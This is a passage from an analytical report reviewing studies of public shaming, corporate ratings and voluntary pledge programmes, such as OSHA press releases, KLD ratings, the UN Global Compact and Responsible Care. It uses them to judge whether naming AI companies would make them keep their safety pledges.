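The warning worked about as well, in relative terms, as the extra visibility did on small debtors in the United States. But landlords who received the list of non-payers became less likely to pay, which cancelled out the warning's effect. Until they saw the list, they had overestimated how many people paid. A tracker of AI laggards could do the same harm if companies believe that most of their rivals have kept a pledge and then learn that half have not, but it could help if they had expected even fewer to keep it.

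Shame may not even explain why the warning worked. If landlords were ashamed of not paying, or proud of paying, the promise of public thanks should not have made them less likely to pay. Manwaring and Regan conclude that landlords did not want people to know that they owned rental property. They could avoid being listed by paying when non-payers were to be named, and by not paying when payers were to be thanked. Reminders of the legal penalties were twice as effective as the threat of naming, and did not discourage other landlords.

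### Complaints about polluting factories in China

In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested how publicity affects companies. China requires its largest industrial polluters to fit sensors that report their emissions to regulators and the public every hour. The system covered 24,620 plants in January 2020, and over a third of such plants had broken an emissions limit in the previous year.

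For eight months in 2020, the researchers checked the readings every day and volunteers complained about violations. The researchers randomly assigned which plants would receive each type of complaint, or none. Volunteers made no complaints about one seventh of the plants. For another seventh, they posted complaints on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and tagged the local environmental bureau. For the remaining five sevenths, they used much the same words but complained privately to either the bureau or the plant.

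On an average day, 0.94% of the plants in the comparison group broke a limit. Private complaints lowered this rate by 24% and public ones by 62%. Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%. The complaints contained no facts that the bureaus lacked, so the public ones had a larger effect because other people could see them.

Public complaints seem to have worked mainly by influencing the regulator. Local officials told the researchers that politicians press them to go easy on important employers, but that protests over pollution can end a career. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints pushed these officials away from promoting growth and towards avoiding unrest. The researchers also hired a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to randomly chosen posts. The bureaus were 40% more likely to reply to those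 posts and over 60% more likely to document an inspection.

Plants that make finished goods did not respond consistently more than other plants, even though they might be expected to worry more about their public image. This also suggests that the pressure came from the regulator rather than from customers. The evidence is indirect, however, because every public post tagged a bureau. The experiment therefore did not test public complaints that involve no regulator, and most criticism of AI companies is of that kind.

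Compliance was also unusually easy. On the inspections the researchers joined, almost all the large plants already had the equipment to meet the limits and had switched some of it off to save energy. The hourly readings meant a plant could not satisfy its critics with a new policy document. Buntaine and colleagues found no sign that plants had tampered with the sensors.

Pressure on some companies might draw inspectors away from others. To check for this, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to receive complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Plants in the comparison group did no worse in the cities with more complaints, so the complaints do not appear to have weakened enforcement at other plants.

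### Voters and a half-kept climate promise

Governments are more likely to act on a broken pledge if voters care about it. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked national samples of Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25%. They randomly varied how far the country kept its promise, whether foreign governments criticised it, which ones did, and how the US government replied, then asked whether people approved of the government's actions.

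Foreign criticism increased public support for keeping the promise, but mainly when the government had kept part of it. People already disapproved of a government that had done nothing, and they had little reason to listen to criticism of one that had done everything it promised. Criticism may therefore do more damage to an AI company that publishes a thin safety framework, about which the public is still undecided, than to one that publishes nothing. The company with the thin framework can also protect itself fairly easily. When the government in the scenario apologised and promised to do better, the criticism lost much of its force, whereas defiance did little to change people's views.

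The experiment did not support Terman's view that criticism works best between allies. Allies' criticism was not significantly more effective than that of other countries, though Democrats and independents were more receptive to it than Republicans were. Still, Tingley and Tomz measured approval of an imaginary government. A voter who disapproves in a survey may never act on that disapproval, and a company answers to voters only through the governments they elect.

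### From students and factories to AI companies

The finding that best applies to AI pledges is that the threat of exposure can change behaviour before anyone is named. It did so among the Vancouver students and the Kampala landlords, and apparently among California's debtors. A watchdog can use this threat at no cost by announcing months ahead when it will publish its list and what a company must do to stay off it.

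The experiment's social setting partly resembles that of the AI industry. Like students in a class, the leaders of the main AI companies know one another and will keep meeting. They also compete for the same researchers. But a student in the experiment gave up only a few dollars and made the decision alone. An executive who feels embarrassed has to persuade colleagues and investors to bear the expense, and they may not feel embarrassed at all.

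Judging by the tax results, a company might write a safety framework to get its name off a list, much as it might settle a small tax debt. Delaying a profitable model for months is more like paying a very large debt, and nothing in these experiments suggests that naming alone would make a company do that. If the comparison holds, naming should produce documents more readily than changes in conduct.

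The 62% fall in violations in China is a poor basis for predicting what would happen in AI, because the plants faced officials who could inspect and punish them, and sensors that showed within hours whether they had complied. The White House accord of September 2026 has no announced means of enforcement, and no instrument measures whether a company tested a model as thoroughly as it promised. Where a government does have such powers, the Chinese result suggests that critics should complain to it publicly, since private complaints achieved much less.

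A randomised test on the AI companies would be hard to run because there are so few of them. Suppose a watchdog named ten of the twenty Seoul signers, chosen at random, and kept quiet about the other ten. If three of the unnamed companies published a safety framework anyway, nine of the ten named ones would have to publish for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The watchdog could learn more by randomising overdue test reports instead of companies, publicising half of them at once and the rest six months later. But a company criticised over one report might hurry to finish its others too, and the comparison would then understate the effect of naming.

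## Studies of companies rated or shamed in public

Rating agencies and regulators have publicly rated or shamed thousands of companies in other industries, but they do not choose their targets at random. The worst polluters, for example, get the worst ratings and also have the most pollution to cut, so they might improve faster than other companies even if nobody read the ratings. The better studies use companies that were singled out, or spared, for reasons that had little to do with their conduct.

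### Poor environmental ratings and toxic emissions

KLD Research & Analytics was an American agency that rated companies for socially responsible investors. Its analysts read company filings, news reports and official documents, and listed each company's environmental "strengths", such as recycling, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste. In 2001 KLD began rating every company in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest American public companies, and in 2003 it added the next 2,000 largest. KLD chose these companies by size, so a company that was about to improve its environmental record could not volunteer to be rated in order to get credit for it.

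Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to compare several hundred companies. They counted a rating as poor if KLD listed at least one concern and no strengths. Companies with a poor first rating went on to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The emissions data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must by law report their releases of some 650 chemicals, so companies could not lower their figures by changing what they told KLD.

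Most of the improvement came from companies in heavily regulated industries, such as chemicals, metals and electricity, and from companies with high emissions relative to their revenue compared with others in their industry. Chatterji and Toffel had expected poor ratings to have the most effect on companies that could improve cheaply or had especially much to gain from improving. In a regulated industry, bad publicity may attract inspectors, so a company has more to gain by improving. A company that emits far more than similar businesses can probably still make cheap fixes that its competitors have already made. One electronics company in the register cut its lead emissions by replacing a plating bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company had supervisors look for leaks every four hours.

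Ratings can also affect a company's share price. Thomas Lyon and Jay Shimshack studied *Newsweek*'s 2009 environmental ranking of the 500 largest American companies. After the ranking was published, shares in the top 100 companies did 0.6–1.0% better than shares in the other 400, after adjusting for market movements, as reported by Social Science Space (2012). For a company worth $10 billion, that is a difference of $60–100 million.

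It is hard to say how much poor ratings lowered emissions. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, analysed 252 companies that reported to the register between 2000 and 2004. Their estimates imply that a poor rating lowered a company's emissions by 83% compared with having no rating, an implausibly large drop. They measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, after adding one pound so that they could include zeros. On that scale, a drop from 1,000 pounds to none counts about as much as a drop from a million pounds to 1,000, so a few small polluters that stopped emitting could account for much of the average reduction.

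In the same analysis, companies with neutral or good ratings also cut their emissions relative to unrated companies, by at least as much as poorly rated companies did. Perhaps they feared a downgrade. But rated companies were generally larger than unrated ones, and large companies may have been cutting emissions faster for other reasons. Sharkey and Bromley adjusted for size, but the result still casts some doubt on whether poor ratings caused the improvement Chatterji and Toffel found.

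### Unrated companies with rated competitors

Grading some companies might also improve those left ungraded, which would help a watchdog with a small budget. An ungraded company could copy its graded competitors, or improve in case it was graded next. To test this, Sharkey and Bromley identified each company's competitors from the wording of product descriptions in annual filings, then calculated what share of them KLD had rated.

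On average, unrated companies did not cut their emissions as KLD rated a larger share of their competitors, but those in heavily regulated industries did. Companies that KLD had rated also cut their emissions more when it had rated more of their competitors. Among poorly rated companies, this was true only in industries with heavy regulation or strong competition.

In the most competitive industries, a poor rating may even have backfired when few of a company's competitors were rated. The estimates imply that poorly rated companies there emitted more than unrated ones until KLD had rated nearly half of their competitors. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that some of these companies had chosen to focus on the market at the expense of the environment. Customers and investors may also have found it hard to punish a poorly rated company without knowing whether its competitors were any better. If so,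 a watchdog should grade a company's closest rivals along with it.

These findings are less secure than Chatterji and Toffel's because they depend on comparing small subgroups. KLD also expanded its coverage in only two years, and Sharkey and Bromley could not adjust separately for other events in those years, such as the 2001 recession. They describe their results for different industries as preliminary and note that five years may be too short for unrated companies to react.

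### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The most convincing study of naming companies is about workplace safety. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator, inspects under 1% of the workplaces it and its state counterparts oversee. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications. The releases described the violations in detail and sometimes suggested that the employer did not care about its workers.

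In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what happened around workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff. A plant fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it, and Johnson found no sign of fines bunching there.

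The main results concern other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, whose managers were likely to see the news. Later inspections found an average of 2.3 violations per workplace near a plant fined just below the cutoff, and 0.40 fewer near a plant fined just above it. Because the regional offices followed the rule loosely, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, or 73%.

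The 73% estimate is imprecise. According to the standard error in Johnson's appendix, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from 0.4 violations to all of them. But it is unlikely to be zero, and some demanding checks support the finding. Press releases had no effect on nearby workplaces in other sectors. Before 2009, fines above $40,000 were followed by better compliance nearby in the two regions that already used that cutoff for press releases, but not in the rest. Johnson also found that workers at nearby workplaces suffered fewer injuries, so employers seem to have fixed more than their paperwork.

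Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28–48%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to get the same improvement as from a single press release. This number depends heavily on how many workplaces are counted. A 2017 draft of the paper counted only those within 5 km and put the number at 40 or more. The effect weakens with distance, but a wider radius includes many more workplaces. In slides from 2022, Johnson reports that workplaces within 50 km improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected every one of them. Press releases still can't replace inspections, because OSHA has to inspect and fine a workplace before it can announce the penalty.

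The evidence on the workplaces that OSHA named is weaker. Later inspections found 1.4 fewer violations at those fined just above the cutoff than at those just below it, but the sample was small. When Johnson left out inspections that followed an accident or complaint, the difference shrank to 0.6 and could easily have been luck. The study is therefore mainly evidence of deterrence, in that employers acted to stay out of the newspaper, much as the students in Vancouver gave more to stay off the blackboard.

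Employers may have cared a little about how local residents and customers would react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. But the clearest pattern concerns workers. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 km in counties where unions were strong, but had no effect where they were weak. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions if they had the bargaining power.

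Another possibility is that the press releases reminded employers that OSHA might fine them too. Johnson argues against this because employers did not concentrate on the violations that the press release described. Both kinds of violation fell by 0.22 per inspection, but the publicised kind were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by only 15%, which weakens this argument. The difference between areas with strong and weak unions is better evidence that workers mattered, although unions can also help workers call in an inspector.

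Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best of them are scarce and can easily find another job, which gives them some of the bargaining power a union provides. If the comparison holds, a report about broken safety promises should have the most effect when it reaches technical staff at the company who care about the promise. But OSHA announced violations that its own inspectors had found, while a watchdog often has to rely on what an AI company chose to publish.

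### Investors who press companies to disclose

All these companies had broken a law or emitted something harmful. A company that refuses to sign an AI pledge has only declined a request, and the closest parallel is a company that ignores CDP. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a nonprofit that asks companies to answer questionnaires about their effects on the climate, forests and water. Companies can ignore it without breaking any law, and most do. *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2022) reports that CDP gave an F that year to more than 29,500 companies that had not replied or had provided too little information, while only about 330 made its A list.

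An F does little to embarrass a company when 29,500 others have one too, so CDP also runs a campaign in which investors write to particular companies and ask them to disclose. CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign* (2025) reports that 223 financial institutions supported requests in 2025 to 1,316 companies that had never disclosed through CDP. Investors sign the letters, and the lead investors follow up during the summer. This is closer to a large shareholder asking an AI company why it has not signed a pledge than to a newspaper printing a list of holdouts.

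Most targeted companies still don't reply. CDP Turkey (2021) reported that investors targeted 1,025 companies in the 2020 campaign and 206 (20%) responded. CDP says companies in past campaigns were more than twice as likely to respond if investors contacted them directly. If that was also true in 2020, fewer than 10% of untargeted companies responded. If the two groups had been otherwise alike, the campaign would have added a little over 100 responses.

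The targeted and untargeted companies were probably not alike, because the lead investors choose which companies to contact. An investor might pick a company whose managers it already knows, or one that has hinted it is nearly ready to disclose. Suppose that 30% of receptive companies and 5% of resistant ones will disclose regardless of what anyone writes to them. If 60% of the targeted companies are receptive, 20% of the targeted companies will disclose. If only 20% of the untargeted companies are receptive, 10% of the untargeted companies will disclose. The campaign would then appear to double the disclosure rate without having persuaded anyone. If investors instead picked the most resistant companies, the comparison could understate the campaign's effect.

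CDP could test fairly cheaply whether the letters raise response rates. Investors would nominate companies as they do now, and CDP would send half of the letters, chosen at random, a year late. With 1,316 companies, it would almost certainly detect a rise in the response rate from 10% to 20%, and would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. But the test would measure only what a letter adds for companies that already face an F if they stay silent, not whether the F itself has any effect.

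The companies with the most to hide seem to be the hardest to persuade. Sustainable Investor's *CDP* reported that in a later campaign, only 8 of 104 targeted fossil fuel companies disclosed, the lowest rate of any sector. It also reported that investors had the least influence in North America, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The campaign measures only whether a company answers. A company that discloses its emissions for the first time may go on emitting just as much, so the campaign is at best evidence about whether pressure gets companies to take part.

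### Disagreement, gaming and the cost of a good rating

Many researchers think poorly of sustainability ratings, partly because the raters disagree. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found correlations between pairs of agencies of 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same thing in different ways. One agency might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits. A company with a bad rating can often point to a better one, and a company that wants to improve may not know which rater to satisfy.

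This is a serious objection to a single score meant to summarise everything a company does. It matters less for a narrow mark, because two raters can reasonably disagree about whether a company is responsible but should rarely disagree about whether it has published a document it promised. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that KLD's bad marks were more accurate than its good ones. Companies with more environmental "concerns", KLD's term for bad marks, went on to pollute slightly more and break more regulations, while environmental "strengths" did not accurately predict either. This may be because a spill is easier to verify than a good attitude to the environment.

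An inaccurate rating can still influence companies if they believe that investors read it and that better conduct would raise their score. But it can also push them to spend money on the wrong things, so its influence is a weak defence of its inaccuracy.

Some companies respond to ratings by getting better at answering questionnaires. Ester Clementino and Richard Perkins interviewed managers at Italian companies for *How Do Companies Respond to Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings?* (2021). Some companies had changed their practices because of the ratings, others had mainly changed what they reported, and some resisted or ignored the raters. Interviews can't establish how common each response is, but they do show that a better score is poor evidence of better conduct, especially when the rater relies on what companies say about themselves.

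The studies of toxic emissions avoid most of this problem, because they did not use the ratings to measure improvement. Companies report their own emissions, though, so they could have lied to the government instead. Sharkey and Bromley reasoned that lying would be riskier in states that inspected more plants. If companies had faked the reductions, the reductions should have been smaller in those states, but they were not. The test is fairly crude, because it used 2009 inspection rates for emissions up to 2004 and classified each company by the state of its headquarters, although its plants might be elsewhere.

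Sharkey and Bromley also point out that the share of rated companies with good ratings fell from 11.5% to 4.7% between 2001 and 2004, while emissions dropped sharply. Companies that were gaming the system should have got better ratings without polluting less. But KLD added many smaller companies during this period and probably gave few of them either good or poor ratings. The share with poor ratings fell too. These trends are therefore weak evidence about gaming.

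Good ratings can also backfire. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos studied some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, and summarised their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). Companies that KLD had praised for their charitable giving then gave less. Lewis and Carlos attribute this to a fear of scrutiny. At the time, many investors thought a company's only job was to make money for its shareholders, and they could take a public reputation for generosity as a sign that its managers were giving that money away.

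This is a problem for watchdogs that want to reward the best AI companies, since investors might take a high safety grade as a sign that a company is wasting computing power or delaying products. It is less of a problem for naming holdouts and laggards, because they have no good safety record to hide. Praise also doesn't always have this effect. As we have seen, companies without poor environmental ratings went on to cut their toxic emissions, perhaps because wasting less material, unlike giving to charity, often saves money.

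### When publicity changed measurable conduct

The clearest improvements came where the government was already involved. Poorly rated polluters improved most in heavily regulated industries, unrated companies responded only in those industries, and OSHA was a regulator publicising its own fines. OSHA's publicity did have an effect of its own, because it made a difference even though workplaces on both sides of the agency's cutoff faced the same law and nearly the same fines. But these studies offer little reason to think that publicity would work equally well without any law behind it.

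Companies could also make these improvements quickly. A factory can fit a missing guardrail or repair a leak within weeks, and may save money by doing so. It would be about as easy for an AI company to publish test results it already has, but no company in these studies gave up anything comparable to delaying a product.

For public pressure to work, somebody also had to be able to hurt the company. Strong unions could do so in Johnson's study, and customers or investors may have done so in competitive industries. Most companies ignored CDP's campaign even though its supporters include some very large investors. An investor that signs a letter but keeps its shares does the company little harm.

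Finally, researchers could detect these changes because the law required companies to report emissions or admit inspectors. A registry like the Toxics Release Inventory could require AI companies to report which safety tests they ran on each model, how long the tests took and what they found, with fines for false entries. A watchdog could then rank companies on those entries instead of on their public statements. Companies could still run weak tests, so someone would need to inspect a sample of the tests.

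## Studies of pledge programmes: the UN Global Compact, Responsible Care and Climate Challenge

Companies in voluntary pledge programmes have made a promise, which makes these programmes closer to the AI case than KLD marking companies down for polluting or OSHA shaming them for breaking the law. Thousands of companies have signed pledges on pollution or human rights, and researchers have checked whether the signers went on to behave better than companies that stayed out.

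The main difficulty is self-selection. Clean companies may sign to get credit for what they already do, which makes the pledge look effective, while dirty ones may sign for protection from their critics, which makes it look useless or even harmful. A simple comparison of signers with non-signers could therefore be wrong in either direction, so how far a study can be trusted depends on how well it separates the effect of signing from the reasons for signing.

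### How the UN Global Compact names its laggards

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced the Global Compact in 1999, and it opened to companies in 2000. A company joins when its chief executive signs a letter supporting the Compact's principles on human rights, labour and the environment. The Compact began with nine principles and added a tenth, against corruption, in 2004. The UN Global Compact's *Progress Report 2018* (2018) counted more than 9,500 member companies. A later LSE blog post reported that over 16,000 chief executives in 161 countries had made the commitment.

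Every member must report on its progress each year. The report is due between 1 April and 31 July, according to the UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Note*. The Compact's website labels a company that misses the deadline "non-communicating". If it still hasn't reported by 31 December, the Compact delists it and publishes its name. Members that missed the July 2026 deadline therefore face delisting on 1 January 2027 unless they report first. To rejoin, a company needs a new letter from its chief executive and must submit the questionnaire in advance, according to Consultancy.eu's *Submitting the Communication on Progress to the UNGC*.

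The Compact does carry out its threat to delist companies that fail to report. It had delisted 1,005 by October 2009, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*. Few watchdogs name laggards this predictably. Companies know the date, get five months' warning, and can stay off the list by sending in a report.

But the Compact delists members for failing to report, whatever their conduct. It doesn't check whether a report is true, and its *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* promises "no scoring or ranking" of the answers. A member that poisons a river can therefore remain in good standing by reporting on time. A well-behaved company that forgets to report will lose its membership, and the Compact acknowledged in an old press release on CSRwire that a company without a report may still be following the principles.

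In the three-option model, the delisting rule raises p, the chance of exposure, to nearly 1 for the promise to report, but does not change it for the promises about human rights and pollution. The rule can therefore enforce reporting without enforcing conduct. Conduct would be much harder for the Compact to police because, as Thrall (2021) notes, multinational companies are so complex that public bodies have little ability to monitor whether they comply with such initiatives.

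Investors do seem to care when a company fails to report. Amer (2018), in *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, measured how share prices moved when the Compact labelled companies non-communicating, the step before delisting. Over five trading days, their shares returned on average 1.6% less than the usual pattern would predict. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $16 million, surely far more than filling in the questionnaire costs.

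This method compares each company's share return with its expected return, so lasting differences between companies that report and companies that don't should matter little. Timing is a bigger problem, because a company may miss its report when its managers are busy with a crisis, and investors could be reacting to the crisis rather than the label. Even if they are reacting to the label, they may care less about the principles than about what a missed deadline implies about the company's management.

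Many companies that miss the deadline are not publicly traded, so being delisted by the Compact cannot lower their share price. The Compact has been more likely to delist small companies than large ones, and less likely to delist companies from countries with well-functioning public institutions. Small companies may lack the staff to write reports, or fewer outsiders may ask them for one. In either case, the list of delisted companies is a poor guide to which members treat people or the environment worst.

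### American members with more policies and more problems

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether the Compact changes conduct. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 had joined by the end of 2009. They measured conduct by KLD's strengths and concerns, for human rights as well as the environment. A company could earn most of the strengths cheaply, for example by writing a human rights policy. Concerns such as labour abuses by suppliers cost much more to fix.

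They dealt with self-selection in three ways. They compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change in other companies' ratings over the same years, which removes any lasting difference between the two groups. They repeated this comparison using only non-members that resembled the members. They also used "instruments", which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect its conduct. These were based on how many other companies in the same sector had already joined, in the United States and in seven other countries, since companies tend to copy their peers.

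The table gives their estimates of how membership changed the ratings, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary between companies.

| Comparison | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Members against all non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Members against non-members of similar size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Members against similar non-members in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
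| Using sector peers' membership as an instrument | +5.08 | +3.53 |

In the first comparison, members gained on average about one extra strength and half an extra concern. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps while neglecting problems that were expensive to fix. Critics call this "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag.

Concerns rose in every version of the analysis, which is good evidence that joining did not reduce the expensive problems. The evidence that joining made them worse is weaker, because members already had more concerns than other companies before they joined, and a company that is often in trouble can easily pick up one more. When Berliner and Prakash measured proportional changes instead, members' concerns rose by about 18%, narrowly missing statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and their strengths did not clearly rise.

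The instruments may not be valid either. If newspapers exposed sweatshops across the clothing industry, many clothing companies might join the Compact while KLD listed new concerns about all of them. The analysis would then wrongly count those concerns as an effect of joining the Compact. The instruments are also doubtful because they produce estimates 3.5 to 5 times as large as the first comparison does.

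The Compact's founders never meant it to police companies. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that it kept its entry requirements low so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve. That would explain why members started with more concerns, but not why they failed to reduce them. Membership may still give critics a commitment to appeal to. Among the world's largest multinationals, members are more likely than non-members to reply publicly to human rights allegations, though a reply doesn't show that a company has changed its conduct.

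The Compact's rules were also laxer during most of the study. Until 2009, a new member could go four years without reporting before the Compact delisted it. The present deadlines are much tighter and should produce more reports, but there is no obvious reason they would reduce hazardous waste.

### Responsible Care and embarrassment among peers

Responsible Care was the American chemical industry's response to public distrust. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

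Responsible Care members accepted six codes containing over 100 management practices, but set their own targets and assessed their own progress. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, since each AI company sets its own danger thresholds.

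When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes. It considered embarrassment its most effective tool, and each year it held thousands of meetings and other forums where leading companies could identify lagging ones and press them to improve. On Snyder's theory, this should shame companies effectively because the critics are insiders. But one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

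King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

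King and Lenox adjusted for how dirty, large and well known each company was, but members might have differed from non-members in ways they could not measure. They therefore ran a second analysis that removed all lasting differences between companies, and found no significant effect in either direction. This analysis is fairer but uses less evidence, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left while the programme was running. The result gives no reason to think the programme helped, but it does not establish that it did harm.

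After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care began cutting their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members. If so, the pledge led non-members to improve while shielding members from criticism. A watchdog that stops criticising an AI company once it signs a pledge could have the same effect. However, members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members in 1990, which would make them look dirtier than they were and leave them with fewer easy cuts.

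*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and handles self-selection better. Companies join Responsible Care with all their plants, so conditions at one plant can affect whether another is in the programme. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes less of a burden, so Dow is more likely to join and bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. But New Jersey's politics should not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. Conditions at a company's other plants can therefore serve as an instrument for a plant's membership.

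A study of Responsible Care found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

If Dow responded to the pressure by moving dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and the instrument would give a misleading estimate. This can't explain the whole result, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used a second set of instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. But their earlier draft found an increase only in some versions of the analysis, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

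Responsible Care may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied many of the same plants with a similar method and found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop production, so a company has its own reasons to adopt safer practices it learns from its peers. It gains much less by cutting routine emissions, which mostly harm other people. If AI pledges work the same way, they should do more to help companies protect their model weights from theft than to make them delay a profitable model.

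### What outside audits added

Critics of Responsible Care got its rules changed. When Duke University's student newspaper reported King and Lenox's results (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002), the programme's defenders replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and was introducing outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems.

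If weak monitoring had been the main problem, emissions at members' plants should then have fallen faster. An early draft of a study by Martina Vidovic and colleagues suggested that they had, and Berliner and Prakash cite it as evidence that outside monitoring works. But the final version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible effect on emissions. It compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and instrumental variables to account for self-selection.

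A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not how much it polluted. An AI company could pass a similar audit by showing it has a safety committee and a written testing procedure, even if the tests are weak. The finding suggests that the label "independently audited" is of little use unless readers know what the auditor examined. It is not evidence against audits that examine the tests themselves.

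### Early and late joiners of Climate Challenge

The studies of the Compact and Responsible Care mostly treat members as one group. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, asked whether it matters when a company joins. They studied Climate Challenge, a programme in which American electricity companies promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. The Clinton administration had been considering tradable limits on emissions, and the industry wanted to show that voluntary action would be enough. Each utility chose its own target, reported on it yearly, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time.

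The early joiners signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiating the rules. The late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and 1998. In a sample of 132 large utilities, the early joiners cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity more than non-participants did. The data showed no such difference for late joiners or for participants as a whole.

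Delmas and Montes-Sancho corrected for self-selection in two stages. They first estimated each utility's chances of joining early, joining late or staying out, from factors such as its size, its membership of the trade association and how often its state's members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They then tested whether these estimates, used in place of the utility's actual decision, predicted its emissions. This removes the influence of private reasons for joining, such as a new manager's concern about the climate.

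The correction works only if the factors in the first stage affect emissions solely through joining, and some of them probably affect emissions in other ways. Early joiners tended to be in states with more pressure for environmental laws, and to spend more on dealings with regulators. A utility in such a state might have switched to cleaner fuel even without Climate Challenge. The study is therefore better evidence about which utilities cut their emissions than about whether the programme caused the cuts.

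### Would a holdout pressed into signing do any better?

Naming can't turn a holdout into an early joiner. If lateness itself leads to symbolic adherence, campaigns against holdouts will mostly collect empty signatures.

Climate Challenge had at least one publicly named holdout. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit, put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Virginia Power's parent company dismissed the charge, according to a trade newsletter's headline. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that such criticism gave holdouts a growing incentive to join as more utilities signed up, but they did not test whether the late joiners had been criticised.

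They argue that late joiners were under less pressure than early ones. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had promised cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged internationally. A utility that joined after that could reasonably expect nobody to notice if it contributed nothing. Journalists already know the name of an AI company that signs after months of bad publicity, so it might behave better than the late utilities for as long as they keep checking.

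The rival explanation is that the late joiners differed from the start, having invested significantly less in environmental improvements than the early joiners. Suppose ten utilities with modern equipment would cut emissions by 10% whether or not they signed, and ten with old equipment would cut them by 2%. If the modern ones sign first, early joiners will appear to do five times as well as late joiners even though the pledge has changed nothing. In that case, persuading a utility with old equipment to sign a year sooner would not cut its emissions any further. The same doubt applies to the White House commitments, whose early signers scored higher than later ones.

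Late joiners also had less time. A utility that signed in 1998 had two years before the programme ended, which is very little time to replace a power station. Some companies whose participation looked symbolic in 2000 may just have been slow.

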